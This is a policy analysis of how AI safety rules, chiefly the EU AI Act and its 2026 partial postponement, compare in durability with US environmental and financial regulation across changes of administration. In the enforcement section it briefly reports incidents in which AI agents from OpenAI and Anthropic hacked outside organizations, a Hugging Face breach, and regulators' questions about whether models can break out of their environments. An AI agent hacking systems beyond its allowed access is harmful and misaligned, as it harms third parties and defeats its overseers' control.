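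The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bullock thinks most AI safety advocates would accept or stop opposing a deal that overrode only the three frontier laws in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act came close to this, and the remaining objections were mostly about its timing, its lack of an end date and how broadly courts might read it.

A federal statute is harder to repeal than a state law. But if one federal law replaced three state laws, a president who did not want to enforce it could weaken the rules for the whole country by leaving the responsible office without staff. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by letting state attorneys general enforce its main duties in court. However, they could not write federal standards or license auditors if the federal office failed to, so a hostile administration could still leave them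 with little to enforce.

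## The EU AI Act, kept in force but partly postponed

The European Union has a single AI law for its whole territory, something Congress has failed to pass for the United States. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and no one has taken over the EU's institutions on a promise to repeal it. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission, the EU's executive, both when it proposed the law in 2021 and when it proposed postponing part of it in 2025. The postponement took effect in July 2026, six days before most duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to begin. The duties that matter most to AI safety advocates, those on developers of the most capable models, kept their original dates.

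### Two sets of duties

The Commission published its proposal on April 21, 2021. The proposal would have regulated AI mainly according to its use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added such rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT, despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council followed in May. The law entered into force 1,198 days after the Commission proposed it.

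The high-risk rules cover stand-alone systems used for sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, and systems that are parts of products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. A company that sells either kind must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the requirements before putting it on the market.

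The second set of duties, summarized by the testing and certification company Nemko, applies to developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the systemic risks.

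The EU AI Act's duty to reduce risk is stricter than anything in SB 53, because a regulator could decide that a company followed its own framework and still did too little.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
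| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026, for those already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

### Who asked for the delay, and why

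In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, urged the Commission to postpone the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and on November 19 the Commission proposed one.

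The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Standards turn the Act's general requirements into steps a company can follow. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, and a standard would specify how a company selling software that screens job applicants should measure accuracy. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows an official standard. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were still unfinished when it proposed the delay.

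EU governments were supposed to name a single contact point for enforcement by August 2, 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who theirs was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Council needed votes from at least 15 governments to pass the delay, so at least seven of those that approved it had not reported a contact point by March, which contributed to the need for the delay.

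These problems only partly explain the amendment, which also removed some duties that did not depend on standards. The Commission presented it as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and help European companies compete. Because the standards were late, people who disliked the rules for other reasons could argue for delay on grounds that supporters of the Act could accept.

The evidence that the United States caused the delay is weaker. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign a code of practice for general-purpose models. But the EU kept the original dates for its rules on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American companies, and postponed the rules that also burden European banks, employers and manufacturers. US officials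 may have privately pushed for a broader delay, but if so, they did not get the part that would have helped American AI developers most.

### How the amendment passed

The Commission originally proposed start dates that depended on when standards or other guidance became available. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and those for products after 12 months. The Commission also proposed final deadlines of December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, and the final law made these deadlines the start dates. The duties therefore cannot begin earlier, even if the standards are ready in early 2027.

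Parliament adopted its position on March 26, 2026, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on May 7, and Parliament approved the deal on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the right-wing Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise and that French centrists and Socialists largely abstained. The Council approved the deal on June 29.

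The amendment took effect on July 27, 250 days after the Commission proposed it. The approaching deadline helped bring about an agreement. Without one, the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2 even though the standards were missing, and few negotiators seem to have wanted that.

### What the EU removed as well as delayed

The delay will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. The rules cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Under the original date, the software would have had to comply from launch. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

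The amendment also diluted several duties:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They only have to take measures to support such training.
- The Act's main requirements no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.
- Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.
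- Companies that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules have to give less information when they register it.
- More mid-sized companies can use simplified paperwork and face lower maximum fines.

Some changes strengthened the Act. The EU banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the new ban to a scandal over xAI's Grok. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, sole responsibility for most AI products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. For those products, the office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties.

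### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Most leading developers chose to show compliance through a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It calls for a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments did, but also requires developers to give the AI Office reports on their models.

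Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral AI also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code set Europe "down the wrong path." TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first list. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. The firms that disappeared from the list were little known, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, and all the large developers remained.

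Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duties behind it. Meta, which did not sign, still has to prove that it complies, and so would a signatory that withdrew. This makes the code sturdier than the White House and Seoul pledges. The amendment slightly limited the code's legal force. The Commission can still assess whether a code is adequate, but it can no longer approve one through a formal legal act that would give it general validity across the EU.

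### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, the date set in the original law. It can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation.

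The AI Office still prefers to begin with discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with developers the office's "first tool of choice." But the office moved to formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to August 24, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 developers.

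The summer's breaches soon became the main test of enforcement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient. Its requests cover, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

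Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The office's questions about containment suggest that it interprets its powers more broadly. If the lawyers are right, the Hugging Face breach fell outside the European law as well as California's.

The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to Gao. The amendment promises the office "adequate resources"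 but sets no figure. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission was still drafting procedural rules for fines in October. Press coverage through early December mentions no fine against a developer of a general-purpose model.

### Whether the EU's procedure protected the law

The Act may have survived because it is hard to change. The Commission has to propose an amendment, and a majority in Parliament must support it. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must also agree.

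The delay is strong evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. All three bodies agreed to it in about a fifth of the time they took to adopt the Act. Requiring broad agreement protects a law only when one of the bodies wants to keep it as it is, and none of them insisted on the August 2026 date. The Act was first seriously weakened 755 days after the EU signed it, compared with 468 days for Colorado's law. In both places, legislators postponed the duties before companies had to comply, so three years of negotiation did not protect this part of the European law.

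The procedure did influence the amendment's content. The Commission had proposed ending the registration of systems that companies consider exempt, and replacing companies' duty to train staff with a task for governments. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in weaker form. The procedure would probably be a bigger obstacle to full repeal, since some supporters of the Act accepted a delay to make it workable. This is untested because the Commission has never proposed repeal.

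The rules on general-purpose models kept their dates, plausibly because these duties had applied for months before the Commission proposed the amendment and most leading developers had signed the code. The code also gave developers practical guidance while the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished, and the Commission could enforce the rules itself without waiting for 27 governments to set up authorities. The procedure cannot explain why the dates held, since the same bodies could have postponed these rules too. The July breaches cannot explain it either, because Parliament and the Council had already approved the final text.

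The high-risk rules still lack most of these advantages. If the standards or the national authorities are late again, companies can use the same argument before December 2027 to seek another postponement.

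## What happened to environmental rules when administrations changed

The oldest US policies written specifically for AI safety date from 2023, so none has been through more than one change of president. Climate policies adopted before 2017 have been through three, and they use mostly the same instruments. The presidents involved also disagreed more sharply about climate change than Biden and Trump have about testing AI models, so climate policy is a hard test of how well each instrument survives political change.

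| Policy | Instrument | US adoption | First serious weakening | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Federal statute | 1970 | 1974, when Congress postponed limits on car exhaust | In force |
| Endangerment finding on greenhouse gases | Agency finding | December 2009 | February 2026 | Rescinded |
| Mercury limits for power plants | Agency rule | 2012 | None | In force |
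| Clean Power Plan | Agency rule | October 2015 | February 2016 | Repealed in 2019 |
| Paris Agreement | International pledge | 2016 | 2017 | US left for a second time in January 2026 |
| Clean energy tax credits | Federal statute | August 2022 | July 2025 | Many ended or shortened |
| Carbon limits for power plants | Agency rule | May 2024 | September 2026 | Mostly repealed |
| Permission for California's 2035 car standard | Federal waiver | December 2024 | June 2025 | Canceled |

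### In and out of the Paris Agreement

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate to approve it. The agreement requires each country to submit a target for its greenhouse gas emissions but imposes no penalty for missing that target. Obama could therefore treat it as an extension of a 1992 climate treaty that the Senate had already approved. A later president could also leave without the Senate's approval.

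President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. A country cannot give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and then has to wait another year, so the United States remained a member until November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden began the process of rejoining on his first day in office, and the country was a member again after an absence of 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. The three-year wait no longer applied, so this exit took only a year.

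The Paris Agreement's waiting period for withdrawal kept the United States in the agreement for a time but did much less to protect its climate policy. While the country was still a member, the first Trump administration stopped working toward its emissions target and started repealing the rules that would have helped meet it. In January 2026, Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate treaty. Only parties to that treaty can belong to the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the treaty without a new Senate vote.

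Domestic orders on climate changed even faster. The Obama administration set up a group of agencies to estimate the harm done by each ton of carbon dioxide. Trump disbanded the group in March 2017, Biden restored it on the day he took office, and Trump disbanded it again on the day he returned to office.

### Eleven years of carbon limits for power plants

Rules on carbon dioxide from power plants took longer to adopt and to undo, but no existing plant has had to cut its carbon emissions under one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first, the Clean Power Plan, on October 23, 2015. It aimed to bring the industry's emissions 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. States would write plans to meet emission limits set by EPA. The agency had calculated those limits partly by assuming that utilities could generate less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar.

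The Supreme Court suspended the plan 109 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal. Many observers considered this very unusual, according to a timeline by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program (EELP). The stay lifted the September 2016 deadline for states to submit their plans, according to Ballotpedia's *Clean Power Plan political timeline*. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case in September 2016 but had not ruled when Trump took office. It then agreed to wait while EPA worked on a repeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Clean Power Plan for Existing Power Plants* (2017). Two of the judges pointed out that the stay and the wait together had relieved EPA of its legal duty "for the indefinite future." The plan remained on the books, without effect, for more than three years after the Supreme Court suspended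 it.

In June 2019 EPA repealed the Clean Power Plan and issued a much weaker rule, which required only improvements that each coal plant could make on its own site. The D.C. Circuit struck down that replacement on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. The decision did not bring back the Clean Power Plan, and Biden's EPA did not want to revive it, but the Supreme Court took up the dispute anyway. In *West Virginia v. EPA* in June 2022, it ruled 6–3 that EPA could not base limits on shifting generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorized a change that large. EPA could still regulate carbon from power plants, but not by the method its first rule had used.

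The next rule, published on May 9, 2024, relied on equipment at individual plants. It would have required coal plants to eliminate nearly all their carbon emissions by 2039 or shut down, according to Plumer's *States Sue Over Trump’s Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants* (2026). EPA finished it early enough that the next Congress could not cancel it under the Congressional Review Act. In October 2024, the Supreme Court declined to suspend it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the challengers would probably win on some points, but he saw no urgency because plants did not have to begin compliance work until June 2025. The late start helped the rule survive in court, but it also meant that utilities had invested little in complying when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

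Trump's EPA still needed 602 days to repeal Biden's rule on greenhouse gases from power plants. The final repeal, on September 14, 2026, removed the limits on existing plants and the requirements for carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide and storing it underground). Lutz and Lawrence's *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (2026) reports that the main trade group for utilities supported repealing the carbon capture standards. Some older and milder standards remain, mostly for new plants, and EPA has proposed repealing those as well. EPA's fact sheet (2026) estimates that the first repeal will save up to $310 billion and the second $370 million, so the standards that have lasted so far cost companies far less than those already repealed.

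Twenty-one states sued on October 1 over EPA's repeal of a rule limiting power plant emissions. They argue that EPA did not properly consider alternatives or the cost of more pollution (Daly and McDermott, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*, 2026). Jones reported in early November that the repeal was due to take effect on November 16 and that no court had ruled on the states' arguments (*Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*, 2026).

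The power industry's emissions had fallen below the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target by about 2019, even though the plan itself did not survive. Cheap natural gas and renewable energy had replaced much of the coal. Market prices favored the switch, and tax credits and state laws helped.

### Why the mercury limits survived

EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from the same power plants had a different history. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate, but it left the limits in place while the agency fixed the problem. By then most plants had installed the necessary equipment or were about to. In 2018, when Trump's EPA was reconsidering the legal basis for the rule, utilities asked it to leave the limits alone. They had spent more than $18 billion on compliance. In many states they needed regulators' approval to recover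 that money from customers, and repeal would have made the spending harder to justify.

EPA has now kept the 2012 Mercury and Air Toxics Standards twice. In February 2026 it repealed stricter limits that Biden's EPA had added in 2024, which returned plants to the 2012 standards, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026). Plants had until 2027 to meet the stricter limits, so many had not yet paid the full cost of complying.

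When opponents of the Clean Power Plan asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, they cited the mercury rule as an example of companies having to comply before a court could decide whether the rule was legal. The Court granted their request in 2016 without giving reasons. Since then, an agency that hopes to make a rule durable by getting companies to invest in compliance has had to consider that a court may suspend the rule before they do.

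### How often courts blocked deregulation

The first Trump administration was unsuccessful in an unusually large share of the lawsuits over its changes to federal rules. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research center at New York University, reported in *Roundup: Trump-Era Agency Policy in the Courts* that the administration was unsuccessful in about 78 percent of roughly 250 cases, many of them on environmental policy. The count includes cases in which an agency gave up its action after someone sued. Bethany Davis Noll, who worked on the project, wrote in *Tired of Winning* (2021) that agencies under earlier administrations had typically won about 70 percent of the time.

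Some agencies lost in court because they skipped public comment, others because they did not explain why they had rejected evidence they previously accepted, and others because they went beyond what a statute allowed. Several early losses involved attempts to postpone rules. In 2017, for example, EPA paused limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells for 90 days while it reconsidered them. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Clean Air Act did not permit the pause.

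The 78 percent figure probably overstates how well courts protect rules in general. Opponents tend to sue over the actions they have the best chance of overturning, and the institute itself argued against many of the administration's changes. Winning a case also does not always restore the old policy. Supporters of the Clean Power Plan won in court in 2021, but the plan did not come back into force.

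The second Trump administration appears to have planned more carefully for lawsuits. In the spring of 2026, E&E News' *Power plant repeal* described a plan to remove the 2024 power plant rule in two steps. EPA would first repeal it on the narrow ground that the required technology was not ready and then propose a broader rule to limit what future administrations could do. If a court rejected the broader legal theory, the narrow repeal could still stand.

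### Why the Clean Air Act lasted while its use changed

Both the power plant rules and the mercury limits rest on the Clean Air Act, which the Senate passed 73–0 in 1970. Congress postponed the act's limits on car exhaust in 1974 and again in 1977, but it has never repealed the law's central duties. In 1990, large majorities of both parties voted to strengthen it.

The Senate's voting rules account for part of the Clean Air Act's durability. After EPA began regulating greenhouse gases under the Act, a Congressional Review Act resolution to cancel the scientific finding behind those rules failed 47–53 in the Senate in 2010. A year later, the House passed a bill to end EPA's power over greenhouse gases, but the same proposal received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that Congress has never rejected EPA's power to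 regulate these gases and has built on it in later laws.

The Act also gives a hostile president less reason to seek its repeal, because it leaves many decisions to EPA, which can write weaker rules. But EPA must regulate pollutants that it judges dangerous, and outsiders can sue if it does not. Massachusetts and other states sued after President George W. Bush's EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act and that EPA had to base its decision on science.

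In December 2009, EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This endangerment finding led to limits on car emissions and supported later rules for other industries. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, according to the National Law Review's *Significant Step Towards Deregulation*, and the first Trump administration left it in place while weakening rules that depended on it.

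The second Trump administration rescinded the finding on February 12, 2026, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA did not make a new finding that the gases are harmless. It decided instead that it had no legal power to settle the question, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* explains. EPA gave three main grounds:

- The Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects.
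- Emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger the public.
- Regulating them would be costly and would make no meaningful difference to the climate.

E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that EPA considered each ground sufficient by itself, so the rescission could survive if courts rejected the others. If the Supreme Court accepts the first ground, no later administration could regulate greenhouse gases under the Act unless Congress changed it. If courts reject that ground but accept one of the others, a later EPA could gather new evidence and issue a new finding. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the rescission an attempted "kill shot" in OPB's *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026).

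The challengers include 24 states, environmental and health groups, 18 young people and an association of electric vehicle companies. They have a promising procedural argument. EPA's 2025 proposal relied partly on a report by five scientists chosen by the Energy Department, and a federal court later ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings and records in running the group. EPA dropped the report from its final rule and substituted its own analysis, without giving the public a chance to comment on it. Agencies lost many cases in Trump's first term because of this kind of mistake.

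The larger legal question may be harder for the challengers. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, a Georgetown University analysis, notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority was still on the Supreme Court when EPA rescinded the finding, while three of the four dissenters were. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said that winning before a friendly appeals court panel would in some ways be the "worst possible outcome" for the administration, because it wants a Supreme Court ruling.

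EPA's rescission of the endangerment finding took effect on April 20, according to Chemnick's *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026). Two days later, the D.C. Circuit put off setting deadlines for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. In late July, most of the challengers asked it to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo its analysis. As of mid-August, the court had still not scheduled the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suspects that the court is delaying until a Democrat might take office in 2029. He supports the rescission and cannot know the judges' motives, but a long delay would help the challengers, since a new administration could stop defending the rescission before the Supreme Court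 decides.

Some businesses also have reason to want the finding back. While EPA had authority over greenhouse gases, companies could argue that this authority blocked many lawsuits over climate damage. Harvard EELP warns that giving up the authority could lead to more of these lawsuits and to new state rules.

### Congress's votes against California's car standards

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles. California can do so if EPA grants it a waiver, and other states can then copy its rules. EPA has granted more than 100 waivers since the late 1960s, but recent ones have depended on who was president. In 2019, Trump's EPA withdrew California's permission to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and Biden's EPA restored it in 2022.

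In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three newer waivers. The most important allowed California to require that all new cars sold there by 2035 produce zero emissions or be plug-in hybrids. The House voted 246–164 to cancel it, with 35 Democrats in favor, and the Senate agreed 51–44 on May 22. Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day. Because the Act bars agencies from replacing a canceled rule with one that is substantially the same, a later Democratic president could find it harder to restore these waivers than Biden did in 2022.

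Private agreements gave California some protection during the earlier dispute. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to meet emissions targets stricter than the ones Trump's EPA was planning, and the following year they signed contracts with the state. The companies wanted to avoid redesigning their cars every time the administration changed. California could enforce these contracts in court, unlike most voluntary commitments.

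### Tax credits that Republican districts did not save

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act expected it to last because the people who benefited from it would have a reason to defend it. Biden signed the law in August 2022, after it passed Congress without any Republican votes. It offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, home improvements, and factories making batteries and other clean energy equipment. By most counts, at least three-quarters of the private investment announced after it passed was in Republican-held House districts.

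In March 2025, 21 House Republicans urged their party to protect energy tax credits. That July, Congress passed a budget law that ended many of the credits early, which was expected to save roughly $500 billion over ten years. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 19 of the 21 voted for it. Republican leaders had combined the cuts with tax reductions that nearly all Republicans wanted, and some of the promised factories had not yet opened.

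Beneficiaries got some of what they asked for. Republican senators removed a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects and gave developers a year to start construction under more generous terms. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived, as did much of the support for factories. Buyers of electric cars, who were numerous but not organized, lost their credit within three months.

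The credits were also vulnerable because they were part of the tax code, which Congress can change through budget reconciliation, the same process Democrats had used to pass them. Winning 60 Senate votes for the original law would have given it some Republican supporters, but Congress could still have used reconciliation to change the credits.

Grants already awarded have been harder to take back. In August 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the administration from freezing $20 billion in clean energy grants, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*. In March, judges on the same court had doubted EPA's claim that the budget law canceled $2.8 billion in grants already promised to cities and environmental groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Justice Grant Cancellation Meets Skeptical Appeals Court* (2026).

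### The chemical industry's voluntary program

So far, environmental policy also offers better evidence on voluntary commitments than AI policy does. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. In the program's first decade or so, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies for failing to meet the program's requirements.

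In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies in the Responsible Care program improved faster than those outside it. They followed several thousand chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of business.

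The members improved more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox also found that companies with worse records for their line of business were more likely to join. This fits the concern that a program without penalties attracts companies that want its reputation without changing much. But members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture, so the program may not have caused the slower progress.

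*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, used statistical methods meant to separate the program's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. In a companion study, however, they found that it reduced the likelihood of industrial accidents by about 69 percent. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while neighbors bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

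*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010), by Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho, examined a federal program in the 1990s that invited electric utilities to cut greenhouse gases. Overall, participants did no better than other utilities, but early joiners cut their emissions more than late joiners, many of which seem to have signed up mainly for appearances. The White House AI commitments of 2023 had a similar pattern, with the first companies to sign scoring well above those that joined two months later.

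### What carries over to AI

Researchers could study Responsible Care because a law required members and nonmembers to report the same facts. Researchers who study AI companies' pledges have no comparable database. California collects some of the missing information under SB 53 but keeps it confidential. Publishing even part of it in a standard form would make voluntary commitments much easier to test.

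The protection that courts gave environmental rules applies to very little of current US AI policy, which consists mostly of executive orders, pledges and state laws. That protection would matter more if Congress required an agency to write rules for frontier models.

Such a statute could follow the Clean Air Act in requiring an agency to act and letting outsiders sue if it does not. It is hard to decide how broadly to write that duty. Broad wording let EPA apply the 1970 act to a problem Congress had barely considered, but it also gave the Supreme Court grounds to demand clearer authority. Narrow wording is safer in court but can miss new dangers, as SB 53's definition of an incident missed the Hugging Face breach.

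AI laws are less likely to gain the kind of support that saved the mercury limits, which came from utilities that had already bought equipment they could not return. An AI developer complies with SB 53 mostly by writing documents and paying staff, and it could stop doing both within weeks of a repeal. Stronger security for model weights would cost more, but a company would have its own reasons to keep it. Companies may have more reason to defend a federal AI law if it also shields them from state rules, much as some businesses benefited from EPA's authority over greenhouse gases.

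AI companies also work on a much shorter schedule than utilities. The Clean Power Plan did not require its first cuts until 2022, seven years after EPA published it, so it had to survive at least one presidential election before it could reduce emissions. A duty to test or report on AI models can begin within months and produce information that stays useful after a repeal. But a two-year postponement could exempt several generations of AI models, while it would matter little for a coal plant with decades left to run. AI regulators also cannot count on the market to reduce risks the way cheap gas reduced emissions by replacing coal, because cheaper computing lets more developers build dangerous models.

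State AI laws have one clear advantage over California's car standards: they do not need federal permission. The car standards needed waivers from a federal agency, and because those waivers were agency decisions, Congress could cancel the waivers by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. That act does not apply to SB 53, which is a state law, so opponents in Congress have to pass a preemption law instead.

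## What happened to financial rules when administrations changed

Congress has repealed neither of its two main financial reform laws of this century, despite several changes of president. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the banking crisis of 2008. The laws have been weakened mostly by exemptions for smaller companies and banks, rules that agencies finished late or not at all, and new leaders at the agencies the laws created.

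| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|
| Final House vote | 423–3 | 237–192 |
| Final Senate vote | 99–0 | 60–39 |
| Signed | July 30, 2002 | July 21, 2010 |
| First serious weakening | March 2005, when regulators gave small companies another year to comply | December 2014 for derivatives; May 2018 for bank supervision |
| Condition in December 2026 | Main duties in force for large companies; audit board smaller | Main framework in force; consumer bureau doing little enforcement |

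### Sarbanes-Oxley and the exemptions for small companies

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. The House passed a fairly mild reform bill the following April, by 334 votes to 90. Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, wrote a stronger one, which a Senate committee approved 17–4 on June 18, 2002. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made it look profitable. The full Senate then passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0, and both houses approved a final version on July 25. President George W. Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom's announcement.

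The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. It limits the consulting work that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit. Under Section 404, managers must assess their company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, and an outside auditor must check that assessment. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Before 2002 the accounting profession had largely policed itself, even though companies choose and pay their own auditors, as AI developers will under Illinois's law.

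Section 404 drew the most complaints, because complying costs small companies far more relative to their size. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, repeatedly postponed it for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. Those companies eventually had to assess their own controls, but they never had to pay an auditor to check the assessment, because Congress permanently exempted them in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies from the auditor's check for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue.

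Evidence supported at least some of this relief. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), the economist Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found that compliance reduced the market value of small companies. The exemptions also left the full duty in place for the large companies that account for most of the stock market's value. What began as a deferral ended up weakening the law, but it left intact the part that responded most directly to Enron and WorldCom.

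### The audit board in court and in Congress

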